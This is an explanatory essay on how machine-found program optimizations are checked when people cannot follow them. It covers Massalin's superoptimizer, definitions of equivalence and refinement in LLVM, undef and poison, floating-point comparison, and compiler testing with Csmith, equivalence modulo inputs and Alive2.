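# Checking machine-found program optimizations that people cannot follow

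## Machine-found code and the problem of accepting it

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest code that behaves the same as some existing code. The word dates from 1987, when Massalin's *Superoptimizer* described one for the Motorola 68020 processor. Superoptimizers often produce code that no programmer would think of writing, and some produce thousands of results in one run. Their builders have therefore had to decide when it is reasonable to use code that nobody has followed. The same decision now arises for far more software, because AI systems also write programs and speed them up.

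### Instructions, compilers and superoptimizers

A processor carries out machine instructions, each of which does one small thing, such as adding two numbers, copying a number or jumping to another place in the program. It works mostly on registers, a few storage cells inside the processor. On the 68020, a register such as d0 holds 32 bits. Many instructions also set flags, single bits that record something about the result, such as whether an addition carried out of the register's top bit.

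A compiler translates a language such as C into machine instructions, and its optimizer tries to make the translation faster or smaller. The optimizer uses general methods, such as computing a repeated expression only once or moving work out of a loop when the loop does not change the result. A peephole optimizer works on the finished instructions, using a table of short patterns and their replacements. For example, if one instruction copies register r1 into r2 and the next copies r2 back into r1, the second copy does nothing, so the optimizer can remove it. Experts traditionally wrote these rules by hand.

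None of this makes the code optimal. Bansal and Aiken remarked in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006) that compiler optimizations really just improve code, and that the name "superoptimizer" is an oxymoron that exists only because "optimizer" already meant something weaker.

A superoptimizer needs a search over possible programs, a measure to rank them by, and a check that a program does the right job. The reference is the existing program, whose behaviour the new code must preserve. A candidate is a piece of code that the search has proposed but nobody has yet accepted. Massalin's search ranked programs by length. It generated every sequence of instructions from a chosen set in order of length, starting from one, and stopped at the first candidate that passed the check, which was therefore also the shortest. Bansal and Aiken used two measures, code size in bytes and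 estimated running time.

This search is difficult because there are so many possible sequences. Bansal and Aiken counted 5,453 single instructions, 29 million sequences of two and 162 billion sequences of three for Intel's x86 processors. They cut the last figure to about 3 billion by skipping both sequences that differ only in register names and instructions that have a more efficient equivalent. Massalin reached sequences of 12 instructions in several hours, but only by restricting the search to a small, hand-picked set of instructions and discarding any sequence with a part that a shorter sequence could replace.

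Later work changed the search more than the basic idea. Torbjörn Granlund wrote the GNU superoptimizer in the early 1990s, and he and Richard Kenner used it to remove conditional jumps from the output of the GCC compiler. Denali (2002) used a theorem prover to guide the search. Bansal and Aiken ran a single enumeration against a large collection of references and kept the results as peephole rules. STOKE (2013) searched by making random changes, and Souper brought superoptimization to LLVM, a compiler framework shared by many languages. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), both LLVM and Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler have adopted the technique. It is still slow, and compiling a standard set of benchmark programs with it took about 37 hours.

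### A four-instruction program for the sign of a number

Massalin's main example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The C compiler on a Sun-3 workstation turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers, by Massalin's estimate, would need eight, and clever ones six, using comparisons and conditional jumps. The superoptimizer found four instructions and no jumps. The input x is in d0 and the answer ends up in d1:

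```
add.l  d0,d0
subx.l d1,d1
negx.l d0
addx.l d1,d1
```

To follow the code, one has to know how the processor stores negative numbers. In 32-bit two's complement, −n is stored as 2^32 − n, so the top bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. When a sum is too big for the register, the extra bit goes into the carry flag. The 68000 family keeps a second copy of that flag, called X for "extend", which the odd-looking instructions use. According to Motorola's *M68000 Family Programmer's Reference Manual*, `subx` subtracts both the source register and X, `negx` computes zero minus the register minus X, and `addx` adds the source register and X. Each then sets X to its own carry or borrow.

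So `add` doubles x and pushes its sign bit into X. Next, `subx` subtracts d1 from itself and then subtracts X, which leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before. The program needs `negx` only for the flag it sets, since nothing reads d0 afterwards. Finally `addx` doubles d1 and adds X. Four inputs give these values:

| x | after `add` | after `subx` | after `negx` | after `addx` |
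|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | d0 = −10, X = 1 | d1 = −1, X = 1 | d0 = 9, X = 1 | d1 = −1 |
| 0 | d0 = 0, X = 0 | d1 = 0, X = 0 | d0 = 0, X = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| 7 | d0 = 14, X = 0 | d1 = 0, X = 0 | d0 = −14, X = 1 | d1 = 1 |
| −2^31 | d0 = 0, X = 1 | d1 = −1, X = 1 | d0 = −1, X = 1 | d1 = −1 |

The program is correct for the input −2^31, the most negative number that fits, but Massalin's explanation, read literally, gives the wrong answer. It says that `negx` sets the carry flag "if and only if d0 was nonzero". Doubling −2^31 leaves 0 in d0 before `negx` runs, so the flag would be clear and the final answer would be −1 − 1 + 0 = −2. (The sentence is true if it refers to the original x, but then it skips the step that needs explaining.) The flag is in fact set, because X is still 1 from the step before and `negx` subtracts it too, so 0 − 0 − 1 borrows.

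Motorola also provides a plain `neg`, which ignores the incoming X and sets the flag exactly when the result is nonzero. With `neg` in place of `negx`, the program is correct for every 32-bit input except −2^31, for which it returns −2. Massalin's explanation fits this incorrect program at least as well as it fits the correct one. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) reprints a three-instruction version for Intel's 8086, in which a plain negation is safe because the step that extracts the sign does not double the number first.

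### How Massalin checked the results

Massalin's earliest check was exact. It wrote each output bit of a program as a Boolean formula over the input bits and compared the formulas of the two programs term by term. For instructions such as addition, the formulas could have around 2^31 terms, and the superoptimizer checked only about 40 candidates a second, which was enough to find programs of up to three instructions.

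Massalin instead ran each candidate on a few inputs and compared its answers with the reference program's. Massalin picked the inputs by hand so that most wrong programs would fail at once. For signum, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer, always gives the same sign, or returns its input unchanged. The next inputs were every number from −1024 to 1024. Testing candidates this way raised the speed to about 50,000 a second and made the long searches possible.

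Massalin first planned to put the survivors through the Boolean check as well. But very few candidates passed the tests and then failed the check, and for most programs of interest the formulas did not fit in memory. Massalin dropped the Boolean check and read the survivors instead, which was feasible because they were only 4 to 13 instructions long. When writing the paper, Massalin had not yet found an incorrect program.

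The value of that record depends on how good the reading was. Massalin's listed tests for signum do not include the input −2^31, and the faulty version with `neg` passes all of them. Only a careful reader would have caught the error, and the published explanation does not cover that case. The GNU superoptimizer's documentation gives a similar record. It warns that a sequence might be incorrect "with a very small probability" and adds that the author had never encountered one.

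Bansal and Aiken report a different experience from Massalin's. They ran candidates on 18 test inputs, 16 of them random, and put the survivors through an exact check, which a number of them failed. This does not show that Massalin overlooked errors, because the two searches differed. Bansal and Aiken covered some 300 kinds of instruction, including ones that read and write memory, while Massalin's search stayed mostly within registers. Their test inputs were also mostly random, while Massalin chose his with care. But Bansal and Aiken had an exact check to catch what the tests missed, while Massalin by then relied on a person to do so.

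### Three ways of failing to follow code

Whether a person can do that job depends on why the code is hard to follow, and there are at least three different reasons.

Some machine-found code looks like nothing a programmer would write, yet people can explain it afterwards. The signum program is like this, and so is a six-instruction program in Massalin's appendix that converts a two-digit decimal number to binary. The input stores one digit in each group of four bits, so a tens digit H and a units digit L make the value 16H + L. The program isolates 16H, shifts it down to 2H, and subtracts that three times, which leaves 16H + L − 6H = 10H + L. For example, 42 is stored as 66, and 66 − 24 = 42. Massalin also collected recurring tricks, such as the pair of instructions that extracts a sign, hoping to build a list of idioms.

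People can check code like this by reading it if the explanation is complete. Another of Massalin's programs divides a number from 0 to 99 by ten in seven instructions. Its comments show the input being multiplied by the binary fraction 0.0001101, which is 13/128, or slightly more than a tenth. But 99 × 13/128 is 10.05, and the right answer for 99 is 9. The program returns 9 because its shifts discard fractions along the way. It is right on all hundred inputs, but a reader could not learn that from the comments alone.

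Other code uses an algorithm the reader does not know, so each line may be clear while nothing in the code explains why the program works. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that rewrote programs for speed. One of these programs finds the length of the longest rising selection from a list of numbers, taken in order. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3, from 3, 4, 5. The original program goes through the list and, where a number can extend the selection, tries both taking it and leaving it, so the work can double with each number added to the list. The agent's version starts from the end of the list and records, for each number, the length of the longest rising selection that begins there. To show that the two programs agree, the reader needs a statement linking the recorded lengths to the calls in the original program,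 and a proof that every step keeps that statement true. Programmers know this method as dynamic programming, so a trained reader can supply the argument from memory. If a search had just invented the algorithm, the reader would have to work out a proof.

Sometimes there is also too much code for people to read. Bansal and Aiken's system learned around 3,000 rules for making code smaller and 2,100 for making it faster, while an ordinary peephole optimizer has hundreds. Each rule is only a few instructions long, and most are probably no stranger than signum. But at ten minutes a rule, reading them all would take about 850 hours, and Bansal and Aiken saw no reason the method couldn't scale to millions of rules. Superoptimizers need so many rules partly because each one is narrow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) notes that a rule usually applies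 to one fixed fragment with particular constants, where a human expert would write one general rule. Reading only a sample would not be enough, because one wrong rule can damage every program the compiler applies it to.

Massalin's procedure therefore depended on the code being short and on there being little of it. Massalin seems to have known this, and wrote that the superoptimizer was best used to supply small sections of code to an assembly programmer who kept the program's overall logic readable.

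### An untrusted search and a trusted checker

Most later builders used a separate checker to decide which candidate programs to accept. They relied on the fact that whether two programs behave alike does not depend on how anyone found them. The search can therefore use any method, however sophisticated or unreliable, including exhaustive enumeration, random changes or a language model. People need to understand the checker, which stays the same from one candidate to the next, but they do not need to read the candidates.

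*EPSO* (2025), a superoptimizer for BPF, a bytecode for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, makes the division explicit, with one stage that proposes candidates and another that tests them for equivalence, meaning that both programs give the same result on every allowed input. The same division survives when an AI agent does the searching. *AsmEvo* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites code for graphics processors, with the original binary as the reference and a check for equivalence before any measurement of speed. Ye and colleagues state their agents' task as a minimization, over replacements f′ for a reference f:

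minimize the running time of f′, subject to a checked proof that f = f′.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, soundness by rejecting everything and completeness by accepting everything. Checking candidates on Massalin's test inputs was complete, because a correct program gives the right output on every input. It was not sound, as the version of signum with `neg` shows. The Boolean check was sound, and would have been complete with unlimited time and memory.

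When people cannot read the code, an unsound checker does more harm than an incomplete one, because it lets wrong code into use and nobody downstream can notice. An incomplete checker only loses some speedups. Ye and colleagues collected figures on both problems from earlier systems. One system, T-LLM, combined a formal tool with a language model acting as judge and had a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%, which is a failure of soundness. In another, an automatic equivalence checker accepted only 38.2% of the test programs. Some of the rest may have been wrong, so this figure gives only an upper limit on how incomplete the checker was.

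Even when trust moves to the checker, people may not have read all the code they are trusting. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers. Those checkers rely on parsers (the code that reads in the input) that no human read.

The case for accepting code on these terms can be stated as an argument about an overseer, meaning whoever decides whether to use the code.

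Premise 1: There is a reference that fixes what the code must do.

Premise 2: There is a checker able to settle whether a candidate does it.

Premise 3: The checker stays right under pressure from the search, which may make a very large number of attempts to pass it.

Premise 4: The check leaves out nothing important about the code.

Conclusion: The overseer may accept a candidate that passes the check without following how it works.

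## What counts as the same behaviour

The first premise requires a reference that specifies what the code must do. A reference program can do this only once someone has decided which differences from it matter. Given the input 7, Massalin's signum program ends with 1 in d1 and −14 in d0. Another program might also put 1 in d1 but leave the 7 in d0 unchanged. The two programs do the same job if no later code reads d0.

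### Four definitions

Let f be the reference and g the candidate. Let x stand for everything the code can read when it starts (registers, flags and memory), and f(x) for the contents of all those places when it ends. The strictest definition is plain equivalence:

for all x, f(x) = g(x).

Under this definition, the signum program cannot replace any program that leaves d0 unchanged. A superoptimizer that insisted on it would find very little, because short programs tend to use registers as scratch space. The usual remedy is to compare only the live outputs, meaning the places that later code may read. If L is the set of live outputs and f(x)|L is the part of the final state in L, the condition becomes:

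for all x, f(x)|L = g(x)|L.

The signum program passes with L = {d1}, but the right choice of L depends on the surrounding program. Including places that nothing reads makes the checker reject good candidates, which loses some speedups, while omitting a place that later code reads lets it accept candidates that break that code. Flags are easy to overlook. The signum program leaves the X flag set for some inputs and clear for others, and a later `addx` would add that bit to its result.

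Sometimes the inputs are restricted too. If the surrounding program guarantees a precondition P, then g only has to agree with f where P holds:

for all x, if P(x) then f(x) = g(x).

The faulty signum program with `neg` is equivalent to the correct one under the precondition x ≠ −2^31. It would be safe where x is the difference of two 16-bit numbers, which can never equal −2^31. But comparing the two programs does not show that every caller meets the precondition, so someone has to show that separately. If no input satisfies the precondition, every candidate passes.

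The fourth definition, refinement, is for references that leave something open. Let B_f(x) be the set of behaviours that f allows on input x. Then g refines f if:

for all x, B_g(x) ⊆ B_f(x).

The candidate may allow fewer behaviours than the reference, but none that the reference doesn't allow. If the reference may return any even number, a candidate that always returns 4 is acceptable and one that always returns 5 is not. If the reference has undefined behaviour on input x, its language places no requirements on the result, so B_f(x) contains every possible behaviour and any candidate is acceptable on that input.

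Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* illustrates this with a function that divides x by y, which is undefined in LLVM when y is zero. A second function returns 8888 when y is zero and the ordinary quotient otherwise. The two are not equivalent, but the second refines the first. The first does not refine the second, because replacing the second with the first would lose the defined result of 8888. Checking equivalence under the precondition y ≠ 0 would miss this asymmetry and allow either function to replace the other.

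Compilers need refinement because translation narrows the set of allowed behaviours. C guarantees the result of adding two `int` values only if it falls within a range that may be as small as −32767 to 32767. As Lopes and Regehr explain, LLVM's addition typically covers −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, and the final machine instruction wraps around beyond that range, so its result is always defined. Each version refines the one before, so the last also refines the first, but an equivalence checker would reject both steps.

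### Undefined behaviour, undef and poison

C and C++ have hundreds of undefined behaviours, such as overflow in signed addition (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*). A compiler can optimize a program on the assumption that it never triggers them. LLVM also has undefined behaviour in its intermediate representation (IR), the language into which it translates every program before optimizing it, partly because processors differ. For example, shifting a 32-bit number by 33 places gives different results on x86 and ARM, and if LLVM chose either result, programs would run more slowly on the other processor.

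LLVM distinguishes immediate from deferred undefined behaviour. Division by zero is immediate, and it removes every guarantee about the run, including what happened before the division. In an example from LLVM's manual, a function prints a message and then reaches a point where its behaviour is undefined, so the compiler may delete the printing.

Treating overflow as immediate undefined behaviour would rule out some useful optimizations. Suppose a loop stores x + 1 in each element of an array, and an optimizer moves the addition before the loop so that it happens only once. If the array is empty, the original program never does the addition, but the optimized one does. If x is also the largest integer, the addition overflows, and the optimization would introduce undefined behaviour into a program that had none. LLVM therefore has the overflowing addition produce a special value, which is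 harmless unless the program later uses it in certain ways.

LLVM has two such values, undef and poison. Undef stands for any value of its type, and each use may yield a different one. It mostly arises when a program reads memory it never initialized. Poison is stronger, because most operations on it return poison. Branching on either value is immediate undefined behaviour.

A 2017 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, explains why undef was not enough. C compilers often replace the test x + 1 > x with "true". If x is the largest 32-bit integer and overflow gives undef, x + 1 can be any 32-bit value, but none is greater than x. The test can't be true, so the replacement is wrong. If overflow gives poison, the whole test is poison, and "true" refines poison, so the replacement is correct.

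### Two rewrites that look safe

Addition is faster than multiplication on some processors, so a compiler might replace 2*y with y + y. For ordinary integers the two always agree, even on overflow. If y is undef, however, each use of it can yield a different value. The expression 2*y uses y once, so the result is even, but y + y uses it twice, and the two uses may yield 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The candidate allows odd results that the reference did not, so refinement fails. Replacing y + y with 2*y is fine, because y + y already allows every even result.

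The rewrite is wrong even in a program with no undef nearby, because LLVM usually cannot determine whether y might be undef. Lee and colleagues found LLVM making similar replacements anyway. One reason they give for letting each use of undef have a different value is that the compiler does not have to reserve a register to keep the value consistent.

Poison causes trouble in a different way. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 2*, describe a rewrite that merges two nested tests into one:

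```
if (x) { if (y) { S } }      reference
if (x & y) { S }             wrong
if (x & freeze(y)) { S }     correct
```

Suppose x is false and y is poison. The reference tests x and never branches on y. The second version computes x & y first. In LLVM, "false and poison" is poison, so this version branches on poison and its behaviour is undefined.

A direct translation of the second version into machine code would probably work, because a processor has no poison and false combined with either bit is false. The danger comes from later optimizations, which may rely on the program never branching on poison, and so treat y as an ordinary value and rewrite other code accordingly.

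The `freeze` instruction repairs the rewrite. It leaves an ordinary value alone and turns undef or poison into an arbitrary ordinary value that is the same at every use. If x is false, the combined test is false whether `freeze(y)` is true or false, so the program skips S as before. If x is true and y is poison, the reference was already undefined, so any outcome is allowed. Freezing y would also repair the replacement of 2*y, since both uses of y would have the same value. However, a freeze can block further optimizations, especially in loops.

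### A definition that contradicted itself

Until someone wrote these rules down precisely, LLVM's developers could disagree about them without noticing. Lee and colleagues found two standard optimizations that relied on opposite rules for branching on poison.

Loop unswitching takes a test that never changes during a loop and moves it outside:

```
while (c) { if (c2) A else B }
        becomes
if (c2) { while (c) A } else { while (c) B }
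```

If the loop never runs, the original never tests c2, but the new version does. When c2 is poison, the change is safe only if branching on poison is an arbitrary choice between the two paths and not undefined behaviour.

Global value numbering finds expressions that must have the same value and keeps only one of them:

```
t = x + 1;
if (t == y) { w = x + 1; foo(w); }
        becomes
t = x + 1;
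if (t == y) { foo(y); }
```

Suppose y is poison and x + 1 is an ordinary number. If branching on poison is an arbitrary choice, the original program may enter the block and pass an ordinary number to `foo`, while the new one passes poison. The change is safe only if branching on poison is undefined, which would make the original program already meaningless. The two optimizations need different rules to be correct, and together they could make LLVM compile a valid program into wrong machine code.

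Different parts of LLVM also used conflicting meanings for `select`, an instruction that picks one of two values, when the value it does not pick is poison. Lopes and Regehr later described a similar conflict over comparing pointers to different objects, where some optimizations assumed a definite answer and others assumed an arbitrary one. A checker for such a language cannot be sound until the language's developers settle on one meaning, because until then there is no fixed set of allowed behaviours to check against.

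LLVM's developers had tried for years to remove poison. In a request for comments, Lopes (2016) reported that all those proposals, including his own, had failed, and he proposed removing undef instead. The 2017 paper developed this proposal. It made branching on poison undefined behaviour, which justifies value numbering, and required loop unswitching to freeze the condition it moves. To look for remaining conflicts, the researchers generated every possible LLVM function of three instructions on 2-bit integers and checked what the optimizer did to each one.

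LLVM has had `freeze` since version 10, but removing undef has taken longer. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers eliminated 302 uses of undef, 58% of the total, from LLVM's own code between versions 10 and 21. It also reports that Alive2, an automatic checker for LLVM's optimizations, found 136 wrong transformations in LLVM's test suite, 25 of which are wrong only because undef still exists.

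Most of the undef values that remain come from uninitialized memory. Making that memory poison instead would break ordinary programs, because poison spreads. C lets programmers pack several small fields into one 32-bit word. To write the first field, the compiled program loads the whole word, changes a few bits and stores it back. This works when the rest of the word is undef, because the new bits replace the old ones. If the rest were poison, the whole loaded value would become poison, including the field just written. Copying memory has a related problem. LLVM often copies a few bytes by loading them as an integer, so one poison bit makes the whole copy poison. If the bytes hold a pointer, the integer also loses the pointer's provenance, which is LLVM's record of which object the pointer may access.

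Lobo and colleagues add a byte type, which holds raw memory and tracks poison and provenance separately for each bit. They also add a load that freezes only the poison bits before interpreting the rest as a number. With both, uninitialized memory can be poison. On 20 programs with 6 million lines of code, the byte type slowed the compiled programs by 0.8% on average and 4.4% at worst. Switching from undef to poison did not affect speed on average. The byte type also corrected 11 of the wrong transformations in the test suite.

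In the proposal *[RFC] Add a New Byte Type to LLVM IR*, Lee, Lobo and colleagues called a byte type "the final piece needed" to eliminate undef. Developers have since merged a simplified form of the type into LLVM, and in June 2026 Böck extended it to MLIR, a related compiler framework. The release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 list support for it in one of the code generators. LLVM still has undef, but its manual marks it as deprecated and allows it only for uninitialized memory. By October 2025, an automatic check was flagging new uses of undef in code submitted to LLVM.

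Removing undef from the language will change which rewrites are correct. Replacing 2*y with y + y is wrong now but will become correct. Some rewrites that are correct now will become wrong. If x is uninitialized, testing whether it exceeds the largest integer gives false today but will give poison after the change, so replacing "false" with that test is correct only until then. A proof of refinement therefore holds only for the version of the language used in the proof.

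### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, about 16 decimal ones. Because of the rounding, the order of a sum matters. Take a = 10^16, b = −10^16 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

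In the second line, b + c should be −9999999999999999, but the format cannot represent that number exactly and rounds it to −10^16. Optimizers often reorder sums so that a processor can add several parts of a long list at once. A checker therefore needs a rule for reorderings that change the result.

Bitwise equality requires every bit of the result to match. It rejects almost any reordered sum, even one that is more accurate than the reference. For example, in 64-bit arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so if the reference used the first order, a candidate that used the second would fail. Bitwise equality also distinguishes 0 from −0, which floating point stores differently. Some of the definitions it depends on are not settled. Lopes and Regehr list as an open question whether a processor may change the bits of a NaN, the marker for an invalid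 result, when a program merely reinterprets an integer as a floating-point number and back.

Equality within a tolerance requires |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for some small ε. Checkers for GPU kernels (programs that run on graphics processors) commonly use it. It allows for harmless rounding, but if the correct results are all smaller than ε, a program that always returns zero passes. A relative tolerance, which scales ε with the size of the result, avoids that problem but is very strict near zero, where rounding can change a result by a large factor. Differences can also add up over successive changes. If a search accepts a hundred changes, each compared only with the version before, the final program's results can differ from the original's by up to 100ε.

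Under exact arithmetic, two programs count as equal if their formulas would agree for real numbers, with no rounding. This standard accepts every reordering, including the one above that turns 1 into 0. It can also reject two programs that always produce identical bits. For example, 1 + 10^−20 and 1 are different real numbers, but the 64-bit format rounds both to 1.

The table applies the three rules to these cases, with ε = 10^−6:

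| Reference → candidate | Bitwise | Within ε | Exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 → 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | reject | accept | accept |
| (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 → 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 + 10^−20 → 1 | accept | accept | reject |
| 10^−9 → 0 | reject | accept | reject |

Whether a verdict is a mistake depends on what the program is for. Replacing 10^−9 with 0 hardly matters if the number is a pixel's brightness, but it could ruin a calculation that later divides by it. Bitwise equality is the safest of the three for an overseer who does not know how the program will be used, because it never accepts a result the reference would not have given. However, it rules out many of the speedups people want from numerical code.

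Even a checker that makes no errors can accept a bad optimization if the definition of sameness is wrong. Kahan summation, a method for adding long lists accurately, works out how much each addition lost to rounding and puts that amount back at the next step. If a program starts from 10^16 and adds 1 ten thousand times, plain summation stays at 10^16 because each 1 disappears in rounding, while Kahan's method gives 10^16 + 10,000. In exact arithmetic nothing is lost, so the correction is always zero and a candidate that leaves it out is equivalent to the reference. A sound checker for exact arithmetic would accept that candidate with a valid proof, and the program would lose the accuracy that was the reason for using the method. The error would be made by the person who chose exact arithmetic as the definition of sameness. To satisfy the first premise, an overseer therefore has to choose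 the right definition as well as supply a reference program.

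## Judging code by running it

Once an overseer has chosen a reference and a definition of sameness, the second premise requires a checker that can determine whether a candidate meets them. The simplest way to check is to run the code, which usually takes very little time and does not require the tester to understand how the code works. But the tester still has to know whether the output is right.

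### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a run's output is correct. Many programs lack a good one, which testers call the oracle problem. For example, people need a weather model because they can't easily work out the correct output by hand. Regehr's *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* lists the need for oracles among the things that make testing hard.

Superoptimizers mostly avoid the problem, because the tester can compare a candidate's output with that of the reference program, as Massalin did. This comparison preserves any mistakes in the reference, but a superoptimizer is meant to preserve the program's behaviour.

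When the reference allows more than one result, comparing outputs can reject a candidate for returning a different acceptable one. Where the reference's behaviour is undefined, a mismatch doesn't show that the candidate is wrong. Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, considered three remedies for LLVM code: generating only tests that avoid undefined behaviour, building an interpreter that detects it, or checking refinement over all inputs with a formal tool. They chose the formal tool, partly because the first remedy would have ruled out much of the code they wanted to test.

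### Testing compilers against one another

A compiler has no reference program, and many different pieces of machine code would be a correct translation of the same input program. Testers therefore use differential testing, in which they compile one program with several compilers, run the results on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of error. With three or more compilers, they can presume that the one that disagrees with the rest is wrong.

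*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its global variables, so a wrong value in any of them will probably change the output. Most of the work went into ensuring that each program had only one correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith puts arithmetic inside functions that guard against overflow, keeps array positions in range, and tracks where each pointer may point to discard unsafe code.

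Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 and made it return true. GCC's developers marked 25 of the bugs as serious enough to hold up a release. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with optimization turned off.

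Differential testing cannot detect an error that all the compilers share. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson had found many shared errors among several independently written versions of one program, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They explain this by saying that most compiler bugs arise in work on the intermediate representation, which differs a great deal between compilers.

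Adding the random programs to the compilers' standard tests barely increased the share of the compilers' code that the tests ran, yet the random programs found bugs the standard tests had missed. A test can run a faulty line many times without supplying the values that make it fail.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs there too, but outside what the proof covered. Six were in the unproved front end, which reads the C source. For example, the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` is always true, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false. Two more came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, where the processor has room only for a 16-bit number, which can go no lower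 than −32,768. The description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, which encodes the instructions, to reject such numbers, and it did.

Csmith found none of the bugs in the optimizing part of CompCert that it had found in every other compiler it tested. In about six processor-years of testing, it found no case where the early 2011 development version generated wrong code. This is strong evidence for the value of CompCert's correctness proof, but only for the kinds of programs Csmith could generate, which at the time excluded those with floating-point arithmetic, recursion or strings.

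### Programs that must agree on one input

GCC and LLVM also came to do very well on Csmith's programs. In a test of a million programs, LLVM's rate of wrong code fell from about 0.25% in version 2.6 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. But developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith reported, so the low rate might have meant only that few of the remaining bugs were of a kind Csmith could find.

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) showed that many bugs remained in compilers. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if they behave the same on every input in I. A correct compiler must produce code for P and Q that agrees on those inputs. Since P and Q may behave differently on other inputs, the compiler has to analyse them as different programs and may optimize them quite differently. The tester can then look for errors in a single compiler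 by comparing the outputs of the two compiled programs, without knowing the correct output in advance.

Their tool, Orion, compiles a program without optimization, runs it on the input I and records which lines the run never reaches. It deletes some of those lines at random to make a variant, compiles the variant at various optimization levels, and compares its output with the original's. Deleting code that never runs cannot change the output or introduce undefined behaviour. However, if unoptimized compilation already gives a wrong output and the variants repeat it, Orion will not detect the error.

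One variant made GCC produce an infinite loop from a short C program that does the following, with all variables except b equal to zero:

```
for each b from 4 down to -29:
  while c is not 0:
    repeat until d is not 0:
      set e to the answer to "is a > 2147483647 - b?"
```

Since c is zero, the inner loops never run and the program should finish at once. GCC moved the subtraction out of the inner loops, so it ran for every value of b. At b = −1 the result overflows a 32-bit integer, which is undefined behaviour in C. GCC then optimized on the assumption that this overflow could not happen, although its own earlier change had introduced it. The original 2,985-line program had not exposed the bug, because other statements in the innermost loop changed b and so prevented the move. Orion could delete those statements because they never ran.

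In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM, and developers confirmed 147 distinct bugs. Of these, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code. All but four of the reports came from variants of programs generated by Csmith, and none of the programs had exposed a bug before Orion changed them. A compiler could therefore pass a very large number of tests and still fail on slight modifications of them. One of the GCC bugs also caused GCC to miscompile a real video player, which other people later reported separately. Le and colleagues tested CompCert less heavily and found problems only in its front end.

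More recent work has combined random programs with stronger oracles. In *High-Throughput, Formal-Methods-Assisted Fuzzing for LLVM*, Fan and Regehr (2024) randomly change tests written by LLVM's developers, optimize the result and use Alive2 to check the optimization for all inputs, so only the choice of programs is random. They found 33 new bugs in LLVM, which researchers had been testing with random programs for more than a decade. Testers of the software that supports quantum programs also lack a reliable source of correct outputs. In *QEMI*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply equivalence modulo inputs to this software.

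### How much a clean record is worth

At Massalin's speed of about 50,000 tests a second, trying all 2^32 values of one 32-bit input takes just under a day. Doing so would have exposed the faulty signum program with `neg`, which fails on a single input. Trying all 2^64 combinations of two 32-bit inputs would take almost 12 million years. At 100 million tests a second, one input takes 43 seconds, but two still take about 5,800 years.

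Testers who cannot try everything often choose inputs at random. If a fraction p of all inputs give a wrong result, the probability that n random tests all miss them is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a program fails on one input in 2^64, a year of random testing at 50,000 tests a second, or about 1.6 × 10^12 tests, would have about a 9 in 100 million chance of finding the failure. Random testing is also a poor substitute for exhaustive testing where exhaustive testing is possible, because it repeats some inputs and misses others. After 2^32 random tests of the faulty signum program, there would still be a 37% chance of having missed its one bad input.

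If a year of random tests produces no failures, then with 95% confidence the fraction of inputs that fail is below about 3/n, where n is the number of tests, or 1.9 × 10^−12. That still allows about 35 million bad inputs out of 2^64. The limit applies only to inputs chosen the way the tester chose them, and real programs use some values, such as the largest and smallest integers, far more often than random selection would produce them.

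### When testing amounts to proof

An exhaustive test proves a program correct if it covers everything the result depends on. Trying all values of d0 would not be enough for a version of signum that also depended on the initial value of d1.

Lopes and Regehr used exhaustive generation to test LLVM's optimizer. They generated every function of up to three instructions from a chosen set, on 2-bit and 4-bit integers, which gave about 44.8 million functions. They optimized these in seven ways and checked the results with Alive, the forerunner of Alive2. Using 4,000 processor cores, they found six bugs that LLVM's developers could fix, and others caused by contradictions in LLVM's rules for undefined behaviour. Finding no bugs would have been close to a proof for functions of that size, but the optimizer could still have had bugs that appear only with longer functions or wider integers.

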